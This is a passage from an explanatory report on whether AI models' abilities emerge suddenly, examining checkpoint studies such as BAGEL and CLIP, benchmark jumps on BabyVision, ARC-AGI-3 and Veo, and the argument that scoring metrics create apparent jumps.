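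Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, applies the term more broadly. He argues that neural networks are complex nonlinear systems whose abilities are truly emergent, like phenomena in physics and biology. One of his examples is a network that recognises cats, an ability spread across the weights of the whole network rather than located in any single neuron or layer. By that standard, almost everything a large network learns is emergent, so the term no longer distinguishes abilities that developers can forecast from those they cannot.

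Which abilities count as emergent therefore depends on the definition. GPT-3's arithmetic is emergent by Wei's definition. It is doubtful that the ability was untrained, since web text contains plenty of sums, and a rising score alone doesn't meet the definition used by Krakauer and colleagues. OthelloGPT is a small network that researchers trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Inside it they found what appeared to be a representation of the board. Nobody compared models of different sizes, so Wei's definition doesn't apply, but an internal model of the board is the kind of evidence Krakauer and colleagues look for. They still consider the case unproven. There is only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to choose its moves, and a later study described its internals as a large collection of rules of thumb.

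For planning safety tests, Wei's definition asks the most practical question, which is whether tests on a smaller model would have given any warning.

### Comparing sizes and comparing checkpoints

Researchers can look for sudden changes by training models of different sizes with the same data and method, then giving them all the same test. Large models are expensive to train, so there are usually only a few sizes, each several times larger than the last. A steep but continuous rise in scores between two sizes can therefore look like a jump.

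The alternative is to save copies of one model, called checkpoints, during training and test each copy. This takes much less compute because a single run can provide dozens of checkpoints, and the number of parameters stays the same. But developers sometimes change the learning rate, the image resolution or the mixture of data partway through a run, and any of these changes can affect the scores. A second run might also turn out differently.

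A checkpoint study shows the effect of training the same model for longer, but not whether a larger model would gain the ability sooner or whether a smaller one would ever gain it. Comparisons between released products are even less controlled, because developers usually change the size, data and post-training at once.

There is little multimodal evidence from either design. Berti and colleagues exclude multimodal models from their survey, apart from results that help to explain text-only ones. They credit Wei's group with a catalogue of 137 emergent abilities in language models but offer no multimodal counterpart. The cases below come from three studies, two of them on CLIP and similar networks, which match images with text but cannot write an answer. None of the three identifies the kind of internal mechanism that Krakauer's group asks for. Chen and colleagues come closer with encoder-free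 models, in which the share of attention going to image tokens in one layer tripled at the same time as the loss fell sharply.

### BAGEL

BAGEL is an open model from ByteDance that both interprets and generates images. Deng, Zhu and colleagues built it from the language model Qwen2.5 and describe it in *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining* (2025). They duplicated the language model's weights. One copy processes text and the images BAGEL interprets, the other processes the images it generates, and the two exchange information through attention in every layer. BAGEL has 14 billion parameters and uses 7 billion of them for each token.

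The training data contained about 5.1 trillion tokens. Roughly half were captioned images used to train the model to generate pictures. Another 1.6 trillion came from interleaved data, which included web documents, video frames with descriptions of what changed between them, and examples of image editing. The rest was plain text and captioned images used to train the model to interpret pictures.

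Deng's group calls an ability emergent if it is absent early in training and present later, so its claims are about checkpoints from one training run, not models of different sizes. The group tested checkpoints on four kinds of task and noted when each score reached 85% of its highest value.

| Ability | Test | Training tokens needed to reach 85% of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | Average of six benchmarks | 0.18 trillion |
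| Generating images | GenEval | 0.68 trillion |
| Editing images | GEdit-Bench | 2.64 trillion |
| Editing that requires reasoning | IntelligentBench | 3.61 trillion |

The group created IntelligentBench for this study. It has 350 editing tasks, and GPT-4o grades the results. In one demonstration of such editing, the group asked BAGEL to surround a statue with the national flower of the country that invented sushi. The model had to work out that this meant cherry blossom, then add it without spoiling the statue. BAGEL's IntelligentBench score rose from about 15 to 45 out of 100 in the later part of training. Before 3.5 trillion tokens, the model often returned the original picture almost unchanged. Such a copy might still earn points for visual consistency, so a score of 15 may represent very little ability.

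Deng and colleagues report that the loss curves did not clearly show the new abilities, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed them. A separate loss for editing examples might have been more informative.

The table shows the order in which the abilities matured, but it gives little indication of how suddenly each one appeared. If a score rose in a straight line from zero to its peak over 5.1 trillion tokens, it would reach 85% of the peak at 4.3 trillion, later than any of the four abilities did. The group describes the improvement in reasoning-based editing as gradual, though large.

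The training recipe also changed shortly before this improvement. The group doubled the resolution of the generated images and raised the share of interleaved data from 25% to 45% of the mixture. Interleaved web data for image generation rose from 5% to 15% of the whole mixture. These changes came after 2.5 trillion tokens according to the recipe, or 3 trillion according to the discussion of the results. The higher resolution largely didn't affect ordinary editing, so resolution alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, but the new mixture could. The group could have tested this by continuing to train a second copy on the old mixture. Without that test, reasoning-based editing is good evidence of an ability that arrives late, but weaker evidence of one that arrives unpredictably. The model was also trained for this ability, since the group had built examples of such edits, with written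 reasoning, for the training data.

### Reading text inside images

There is better evidence of a sudden change in how CLIP models learn to read. In *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models*, Park, Chun and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on DataComp-1B, which contains 1.4 billion captioned web images. They did three training runs, of 256 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion samples, and tested 32 evenly spaced checkpoints from each.

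The test used 3,000 sets of three items: a caption, an ordinary picture of what it describes, and a picture of the caption's words. The model received the picture of the words and had to rank the matching caption first, which a model that cannot read would almost never do.

In all three runs, the ability appeared abruptly at around 200 million samples. By contrast, accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, improved steadily from the start. 200 million samples is 78% of the way through the shortest run but only 16% of the way through the longest, so the learning-rate schedule is unlikely to have determined the timing. The checkpoints in the longest run are 40 million samples apart, so the timing of the change there is approximate.

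Park's group then tested 114 public CLIP-type models with different architectures and training data. Reading ability was low in the weaker models and rose sharply at an ImageNet accuracy of about 40%, which agrees with the training runs. However, the public models differ in too many ways to show what causes the rise.

Many images on the web contain words that their captions repeat, such as a poster captioned with its own slogan, and a model can match these images to their captions by learning to read. Such images were in the training data from the beginning, so they cannot explain why the ability appeared late. Park and colleagues suggest that the training objective first rewards a model for recognising the general content of a picture, and that reading helps only once these easier gains are used up. They did not test this explanation, which they could have done by changing the number of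 images that contain text.

The models also learned only a limited kind of reading. They matched the picture of the words to the caption in over 70% of cases, but to the ordinary picture of the same scene in at most about 10%. The ability to match the two pictures appeared later, and a larger model trained on 1.28 billion samples reached about 20%. The models may therefore recognise the shapes of words without connecting them firmly to their meanings. A safety test that uses only one of these tasks could seriously overestimate or underestimate how well a model understands the writing in an image.

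### The red circle

In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) found that drawing a red circle around part of an image directs CLIP to that part. Nobody had trained CLIP to do this. In one test, the researchers circled parts of a bird, such as its beak or tail, and used CLIP's scores to match each circle to the name of a part. The best CLIP model got 58.2% of the matches right, compared with 25.5% when the researchers cropped the image around each part instead, and 8.2% for guessing.

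They then compared models that differ in size and training data. In the table, "CLIP-type" marks a model that other researchers trained with CLIP's method, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

| Model | Parameters in the vision encoder | Training images | Names matched correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 87 million | 400 million | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 400 million | 22.2% |
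| CLIP RN50x16 | 167 million | 400 million | 30.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 400 million | 47.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 304 million | 400 million | 58.2% |
| CLIP-type ViT-L/16 | 303 million | 15 million | 15.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 2 billion | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 1.84 billion | 2 billion | 50.4% |

Shtedritski and colleagues call this an emergent ability and say that only the larger models show it reliably. But the smallest CLIP model in the table already scores more than twice chance, and the models in between have intermediate scores. The last 10 points come from higher-resolution images, with no additional parameters. The researchers also chose the mark's shape, colour and size by testing variants on the same bird pictures with the best CLIP model, and a smaller model might have responded better to a different mark. Responding to the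 red circle is clearly a surprising ability that the models weren't trained for, but it fits Wei's definition poorly.

Training data seem to matter at least as much as model size. A model with 303 million parameters, trained on 15 million images, scored lower than even the smallest CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million. OpenCLIP was trained on five times as many images as CLIP but scored lower at the same model size. The researchers suspect that whoever assembled its data favoured attractive pictures and discarded those that people had drawn on.

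Pictures with such marks are very rare in CLIP's training data. The researchers found 70 in a sample of 6 million images, or about 0.001%. At that rate, the full set of 400 million would contain roughly 4,700. CLIP could apparently learn a general behavior from these few examples, so it is hard for a developer to list a model's likely abilities by looking through its data.

The same examples probably also taught CLIP a harmful association between circles and crime, since news outlets often circle suspects and missing people in photographs. When the researchers drew a circle on computer-generated faces, the share that the best CLIP model classified as criminal, a thief or suspicious rose from 63.9% to 80.9%. The share rose in all four vision transformer models, including the smallest, and fell slightly in the only model of another type. A developer who tested only how well CLIP locates things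 would have found the useful ability but missed this association.

### Separate skills that combine

One proposed cause of late abilities is that a task needs several skills at once. Suppose a task needs three skills, and the model fails if any of them fails. If each skill works half the time, independently of the others, the model completes 12.5% of the tasks. If each works 90% of the time, it completes 73%. The combined score stays low for a long time and then rises steeply, even if the separate skills improve steadily. Wei's group adds that reasoning with many sequential steps may need a minimum number of layers, which would create a true threshold in size.

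Deng and colleagues interpret BAGEL in this way. Understanding and generation appeared early, editing needs both, and reasoning-based editing also needs knowledge and planning. When the group withheld the visual tokens that carry the picture's meaning, ordinary editing barely got worse, but the score for reasoning-based editing fell by 16%, which fits the idea that reasoning-based editing uses an additional skill.

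The timing fits less well. By 0.68 trillion tokens, understanding and generation had both reached at least 85% of their peaks. If success at editing were the product of the two, it would have been at about 72% of its own peak by then, and slightly more progress in each would have taken it to 85%. Editing took almost 2 trillion more tokens to reach that level. This is only a rough check, because benchmark scores are not probabilities, but it suggests that BAGEL also had to learn something specific to editing, such as which parts of a picture to leave alone. A proper test would measure the separate skills on the same pictures at every checkpoint and see whether they predict the combined score.

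### Visual knowledge from text

A model may also learn part of a visual ability from text, before it sees any images. Language models trained only on text can write code that draws recognisable scenes, so they must have learned something about shapes and positions. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Before Seeing*, investigated which kinds of text teach this.

Researchers trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then connected each model to the same vision encoder and gave it the same modest amount of training on images, so that differences in the final scores came from the language models. Scores generally rose with model size and the amount of text. But on tasks such as counting objects and judging positions in space, small models soon stopped benefiting from more text, while the largest continued to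 improve. A developer who had tested only small models would have underestimated the value of more text for a large one.

In further experiments, the group fixed the model size at 3 billion parameters and the amount of text at 30 billion tokens, and varied the content. Increasing the share of code, mathematics and scientific reasoning improved visual scores until these made up about 75% of the text. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but a small amount was enough. Reasoning text improved results on reasoning tasks with all three vision encoders the group tried, but results on perception tasks varied with the encoder. Perception also depended more than reasoning on the later training with images. When the group removed the perception examples from that training, performance fell most on reading text and charts.

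Han and colleagues conclude that language models bring to vision an ability to reason, which comes mainly from reasoning text, and a fairly separate, weaker basis for perception, which comes from varied text. The evidence for this division is modest. Across 105 models, the scores that should rise together had correlations of only 0.33 and 0.37. In a search over mixtures of reasoning text and visual description, the average scores were all between 30.7% and 32.7%. Every experiment used the same random seed, so some of the differences may be noise. The group presents the broader claim, that reasoning learned from text transfers directly to images, as a hypothesis.

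Some of the improvement may also have little to do with vision, because the group's 16 benchmarks include MMMU and MathVista, where written descriptions can largely replace the images. The gains on counting and spatial tasks are harder to explain this way.

If reasoning does carry over from text, an ability that appears suddenly during multimodal training may be partly an old one that the model can now apply to images. This could be true of BAGEL, which started from the trained language model Qwen2.5. Its score on IntelligentBench rises from 44.9 to 55.3 when it writes out its reasoning before editing a picture, so verbal reasoning helps. Researchers could ask the original Qwen2.5 to plan the same edits from written descriptions of the pictures. If its plans were already good, BAGEL's late improvement would come more from learning to connect language with images than from learning to reason,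 and tests on the text model could have given some warning.

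## How sharply do scores rise from one released model to the next?

Many developers keep the sizes and checkpoints of their strongest models secret, so outsiders usually cannot compare them, but they can still run the same benchmark on each newly released model and see how the score changes. Most public claims about sudden progress are based on these comparisons.

A release jump is a large rise in score between two released models, whatever caused it. Such a jump is weak evidence of an emergent ability in Wei's sense, because developers rarely change only a model's size between releases.

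### BabyVision

In January 2026, Chen, Xie and colleagues released *BabyVision*, a benchmark of 388 questions they wrote after consulting textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The questions cover 22 kinds of task, such as spotting small differences, following lines and imagining how a paper shape folds. In one picture, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins, and the model must say which item goes into which bin. Gemini 3 Pro switched lines at a crossing and got two of the bins the wrong way round.

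Sixteen adults answered every question and averaged 94.1%. The researchers ran each model three times at its highest reasoning effort and averaged the results, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model, at 49.7%. They also gave 20 of the questions to children, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

Much higher scores followed within months. Alibaba (2026) released Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and reported 82.0% for it. That figure comes from Tabbit's *Qwen3.8 Max* (2026), a translated copy of the release notes on a browser company's website. Tabbit labels the copy unverified, but its text and coding scores match those on the model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team. The copy's BabyVision scores for Qwen3.7-Plus also match those listed on the card for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B.

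Chen and colleagues measured the table's scores for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Alibaba reported the rest. A code interpreter lets a model write and run programs, for example to enlarge or measure parts of a picture.

| Model | Without code interpreter | With code interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.4% | 81.2% |
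| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 82.0% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |

The best score without code rose by 32 points in about seven months. Scores rose by 31 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by only 6 from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 388 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so chance could account for a good part of the Gemini rise, but could not account for the GPT rise.

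The two models with 27 billion parameters are the most informative pair. The newer one scores 37 points higher, and size can't explain the gain because it is the same in both. Better data, different post-training and longer reasoning could all have contributed, but Alibaba's figures don't show which did.

Letting a model run code can raise its score more than a new release does. Code adds 53 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Opus 4.8 goes from 27 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro to 13 points ahead. A chart that mixed scores with and without code could therefore show a large jump between models of equal visual ability. The adults, who scored 94.1%, had no code interpreter, so the fairest comparison is still with the 82.0% scored without code.

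Alibaba stands to gain from these results, and its notes do not give the number of runs behind the BabyVision scores. Outsiders can check the 27B result, because that model's public weights accept images. The largest model's public weights accept only text, so outsiders can test its vision only through Alibaba's hosted version. Su and colleagues' own tests on HumanSightBench give some independent support for the general picture, since Qwen-3.8-Max also scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol there.

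An overall score can hide much sharper differences on single tasks. In the original BabyVision results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% on a task called Lines Observation, GPT-5.2 scored 55.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 scored zero. The published percentages imply that this task has just nine questions, each worth about 11 percentage points, so these gaps alone are weak evidence that an ability suddenly appeared.

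### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player receives no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it needs. People can solve all the games.

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.37%, which became 0.50% when the foundation revised its paper in April. On 24 July, it reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

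In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work. OpenAI designed these features for its own models. The table shows Astra's scores at each level of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
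|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness raises the score by 36 points, more than the 33-point gap between Claude Opus 5 in July and Astra in September. The change also lowers the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000.

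Reasoning effort greatly affects Astra's score in the Standard harness but barely changes it in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra scores 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness even with no reasoning, which suggests that access to earlier work matters more there than long reasoning. In the Standard harness, Astra scores half as much with low effort as with no reasoning, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why.

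ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers because it gives every model the same simple interface. The 62.7% score is therefore the one to compare with the March and July results. The 99.9% score better indicates what a customer could achieve with Astra and OpenAI's own memory features. An equivalent harness might also have raised Claude Opus 5's score, so the gap between 30.16% and 99.9% reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

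None of this has to involve better vision. Astra's notes describe the games in coordinates and colour numbers. One note puts the player at (24,20), facing west, and another describes a plan to change the length of the "color-8" mechanism. In a separate test where Astra could run code, it wrote programs to parse the board. The model therefore probably receives the games as grids of numbers rather than pictures, although ARC Prize's announcement does not specify the format.

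Such a grid gives a model the exact colour of every cell. The model does not have to trace a faint line or judge where one shape ends, the tasks that make BabyVision hard. Its score can rise because it explores better, remembers more or plans further ahead, even if it gets no better at interpreting photographs.

### How a steady rise can look like a step

Astra's scores fit a smooth rise as well as they fit a sudden jump, though ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in the abilities of leading models. The best score in the Standard harness rose by about 7 points a month from March to July and by about 24 points a month from July to September. Steady underlying progress could produce this pattern, because a score that starts near 0% and cannot exceed 100% often follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest in the middle.

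One way to allow for this is to use odds, which divide the score by the distance left to 100%. A score of 0.50% gives odds of 0.5/99.5, or 0.005. The odds were 0.43 in July and 1.68 in September. They multiplied by about 3.0 a month in the first period and 2.7 a month in the second, so by this measure progress slowed slightly.

The next table shows a hypothetical curve that starts at 0.5% and whose odds triple every month.

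| Months after launch | Score on the curve | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 1.5% | – |
| 2 | 4% | – |
| 3 | 12% | – |
| 4 | 29% | 30.16% |
| 5 | 55% | – |
| 5⅓ | 64% | 62.7% |

Someone who tested models only in March and September would see scores of 0.5% and then 62.7%, and might reasonably call that a leap. Monthly tests along this curve would give warning of the rise, at least from the third month. The July result already makes the September one less surprising.

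Three scores are not enough to prove that progress was smooth, because a real leap in May followed by slower improvement could produce the same scores. The models also come from two companies, so the curve does not show how either company's models improved. Scores for more models released between March and July would help show whether there was a leap.

Scores on individual games may still jump. ARC Prize observed that once a leading model infers how a game works, it usually finishes in about as many actions as a person. Inferring one rule could therefore raise a game's score from near zero to near the maximum. The average over many games would rise more smoothly, because the model would not work out every game at the same time.

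### From Veo 2 to Veo 3

Veo, Google's video generator, is not a language model, but it takes images and text as input. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google itself, compares two versions of Veo on tasks that neither was trained to do. The researchers gave Veo a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. They analysed 18,384 videos. They judged Veo 3's videos themselves on 62 tasks and measured performance more systematically on seven others, usually for both versions.

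In the maze task, Veo is asked to slide a red circle along the white path to a green circle, and a program checks that the red circle did not cross a wall. Veo 2 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on 14% of 5-by-5 mazes, and Veo 3 on 78%. If all the mazes were equally hard, about 1.5% of Veo 2's individual attempts and 14% of Veo 3's would have succeeded. The improvement is large by either measure, but Veo 3 was probably still far from reliable.

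In another task, Veo gets a picture of one to nine animals and has to line them all up on a white background. The researchers counted the separate objects in the last frame. Veo 2 performed at about chance, while Veo 3 reached up to 93% with ten attempts. A system that produced a random number of animals from one to nine each time would get the number right at least once in ten attempts for about 69% of the pictures, so the rise from chance to 93% is smaller than it sounds.

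The researchers call Veo 3's abilities emergent only in the looser sense that nobody trained the model for the tasks. They do not compare Veo models of different sizes.

It is also unclear which part of the system solved the tasks, because Google's interface uses a language model to rewrite the user's instruction before the video model receives it. Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved some tasks, such as Sudoku. They therefore tested Gemini 2.5 Pro alone on several key tasks, including the mazes and completing symmetrical patterns, and found that it could not reliably solve them from the image.

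This check makes it unlikely that the language model worked out the route and described it to Veo. It is less informative about the difference between versions, because a rewriter could help without solving the maze, for instance by describing the required movement more clearly, and the study does not test Veo 2 and Veo 3 without the rewriter. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Veo 3 on small mazes when the researchers presented them as text characters, so Gemini's difficulty was at least partly in reading the image.

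Prompt wording also affected scores. On the symmetry task, Veo 3's single-attempt success rate differed by 40 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for recognisable shapes, and by 64 points for random patterns. If a prompt happens to suit the newer version, part of the apparent improvement comes from the prompt.

### What changes between releases

Comparing successive released models cannot separate the effects of size, data, post-training, reasoning time and tools. Some of the same studies also compare models or settings that differ mainly in one respect, which gives an idea of how much each change can matter.

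| What changed | Comparison | Test | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Qwen3-VL Thinking, 4 billion to 235 billion parameters | BabyVision | 14.6% to 22.2% |
| Training to reason before answering | Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters, Instruct to Thinking version | BabyVision | 19.5% to 22.2% |
| Training on 1,400 similar questions | Qwen3-VL Thinking with 8 billion parameters | BabyVision | 13.1% to 17.9% |
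| Data and training method, at the same size | Qwen3.6-27B to Qwen3.8-27B | BabyVision | 28.9% to 65.7% |
| Code interpreter | Claude Opus 4.8, without to with | BabyVision | 28.4% to 81.2% |
| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra, low to maximum | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 17.5% to 62.7% |
| Memory between requests | GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, Standard to Provider Adapter harness | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% to 98.6% |

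The gains in these rows cannot be added together to explain a jump between releases, because they come from different models and two different tests. But they show that scores can rise sharply without an increase in model size. Within Qwen3-VL, having almost 60 times as many parameters raised the score by less than 8 points, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the 4-billion one. The largest model is a mixture of experts, so it has far fewer than 60 times as many active parameters. A bigger model might also gain more if its developer improved the training data at the same time.

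Tools and reasoning effort are the easiest factors to control, since a tester can run the same model with and without them. Using them to bring out a model's best performance is called elicitation. If testers give a new model a code interpreter but don't retest the old model with one, they will credit the new model with an improvement that the old one might have shared.

BabyVision's questions are public, and its images came from the internet, so a later model may have seen some of them. A developer could also train a model on new puzzles of the same types, which is harder for an outsider to detect. Chen and colleagues tested whether such training would help. They gathered 1,400 examples, removed duplicates and trained a small Qwen3-VL model on them with reinforcement learning for about three days on eight processors.

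The overall gain was under 5 points, but results varied widely by task. Scores for completing two-dimensional patterns rose from 23.3% to 45.0%, while scores for following connected lines fell from 12.3% to 3.5%. Chen's group suspects that the training mainly encouraged longer reasoning in words, which is little help in following a line. Scores for each task could therefore help explain a later jump. Alibaba publishes only the total for BabyVision, so its 37-point rise at 27 billion parameters could reflect a broad improvement in vision or a very large one on certain kinds of puzzle.

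The time between releases also affects how sharp a jump looks. Google announced Veo 2 in December 2024 and Veo 3 in May 2025, five months apart, but released them in April and July 2025, three months apart. The 64-point gain on mazes is about 13 points a month measured between announcements and 21 measured between releases. Neither pair of dates shows when Google first had a version that could solve the mazes. Google could find out by testing checkpoints from the months in between.

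## Are the jumps real, or produced by the way performance is scored?

The rule for scoring a benchmark can make scores jump even when the models improve steadily. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that at least some of the emergent abilities reported in language models arise this way. Testing more checkpoints shows more precisely when a score rose, but the rise may still be due more to the scoring rule than to the model.

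### Smooth progress under an all-or-nothing score

A metric is the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Exact match, one of the most common metrics, gives a point only if the whole answer is right.

Suppose an answer takes L steps, such as the digits of a sum, and the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. (L here is the number of steps, not the loss as in the scaling laws.) The average score under exact match is then p^L. For a ten-step answer, a p of 0.50 gives a score of 0.1%, 0.90 gives 35% and 0.99 gives 90%. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 therefore adds more to the score than raising it from 0.50 to 0.90.

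Schaeffer's group combined this with a scaling law. The loss on each step is the negative logarithm of p, so p = exp(-loss) and the exact-match score is exp(-L × loss). The table shows a ten-step task with invented numbers, in which the loss on each step halves every time the model's size quadruples.

| Parameters | Loss per step | p | Average number of wrong steps | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
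| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 4 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 1.8% |
| 16 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 64 billion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 37% |
| 256 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 61% |
| 1,024 billion | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 78% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily from the start, while the exact-match score barely rises at first. On a test with 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero. A researcher who tested only the models with 4 and 256 billion parameters would see the score jump from 2% to 61%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore attribute the apparent jumps to small tests and widely spaced model sizes as well as to the metric.

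In this example, where each row is a fourfold increase in size, a longer answer delays the rise but doesn't make it steeper. To reach any given score, the ten-step task needs a model 100 times the size that the one-step task needs. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives a general version of this delay. If the error rate on each part of an answer shrinks in proportion to scale^-a, success on a k-part answer becomes visible under exact match at about k^(1/a) times the scale required for a one-part answer.

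Multiple-choice scoring can hide progress even when a question takes only one step to answer, because a model gets the point only if the correct option has the highest probability. If one wrong option stays at 0.40 while the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.39, the score is still zero. However, the score on a whole benchmark would jump only if the correct option became the most probable on many questions at about the same model size.

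### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and vision networks

Schaeffer's group tested the argument on the GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered, which had 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match scores stayed low and then rose sharply as the models got larger. When the group scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match, and scores fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

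Berti and colleagues find this less convincing. They point out that the plots with more test questions use a logarithmic axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. They also question whether edit distance measures arithmetic. If a model answers 2,724 when the correct sum is 9,724, only one digit is wrong, but the error is 7,000. This objection matters if the aim is to measure useful arithmetic, but less if it is to find early signs of progress, because a model that gets three of four digits right has probably learned something. With only four model sizes, and none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, neither side can say much about the shape of the curve where the score rose most.

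The second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Schaeffer and colleagues reasoned that if a model family really gained an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand. This percentage would be less striking if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway.

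The count also depends on what qualifies as a jump. Schaeffer's group used an "emergence score", which divides the total rise by a typical change between neighbouring model sizes. According to Berti and colleagues, a case needed a score above 100 to count. They consider this too strict and suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also qualify. In their example, four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a jump but has an emergence score of 8.5. That is below even their proposed range, so a single cut-off may not work when there are so few models.

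Some jumps may also appear by chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which could give nearly 90,000 combinations. Someone who searched all of them for steep rises would probably find some that were only noise.

For the third test, Schaeffer's group deliberately produced apparent emergence in vision networks. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then invented a metric that counts a reconstruction as a success only if its error is below a chosen cut-off. With certain cut-offs, the same networks appeared to suddenly gain the ability to reconstruct images.

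"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reports experiments on networks that classify handwritten digits and characters. Accuracy on single images rose gradually with network size, but it appeared to jump when a network had to classify every image in a group correctly. These experiments prove that a metric can create an apparent jump, but they can't show how many of the published jumps in language models came about this way.

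In 2023 Schaeffer's group knew of no abrupt changes of ability in vision models. Park and colleagues later reported one, in which CLIP models suddenly began to read. Their test required the correct caption to rank first, so the metric may have made the change look more abrupt. But ImageNet accuracy also depends on which answer ranks first, and it rose steadily in the same runs, so the scoring rule alone probably doesn't explain why reading appeared so late. Plotting the average rank of the correct caption would help settle this.

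Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the way researchers analyzed results created some of the reported cases of emergent abilities, and that a sharp rise under exact-match scoring is weak evidence of a sharp change in the model. They do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Thresholds that remain under smoother metrics

Some jumps remain when researchers use metrics that give partial credit. Berti's group lists modular arithmetic, questions about the periodic table, transcription into phonetic symbols and French-to-English translation as examples. The translation example is doubtful because it used BLEU, which scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with a reference translation. BLEU gives partial credit, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that it can still change abruptly. It usually counts shared sequences of up to four words, and a translation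 with no shared four-word sequence can score zero even if it shares many shorter ones.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) offer stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained text models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks. Models of different sizes scored about the same when their pretraining loss was equal. A small model trained long enough could therefore match a larger one trained on less data.

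Scores improved from the beginning on eight of the benchmarks. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (exam questions with four options), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Du's group suspects that these tasks are simply harder, since one of the eight benchmarks that improved from the start is also multiple-choice.

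The group then measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval in two other ways. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (lower is better), improved earlier. Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement doesn't show any knowledge of the answers. A model that always puts all its probability on option A has an average Brier score of 1.5. One that always gives each of the four options 0.25 scores 0.75 because it is less overconfident, though it knows no more about the questions. Scores became better than 0.75 only after the loss fell below the threshold.

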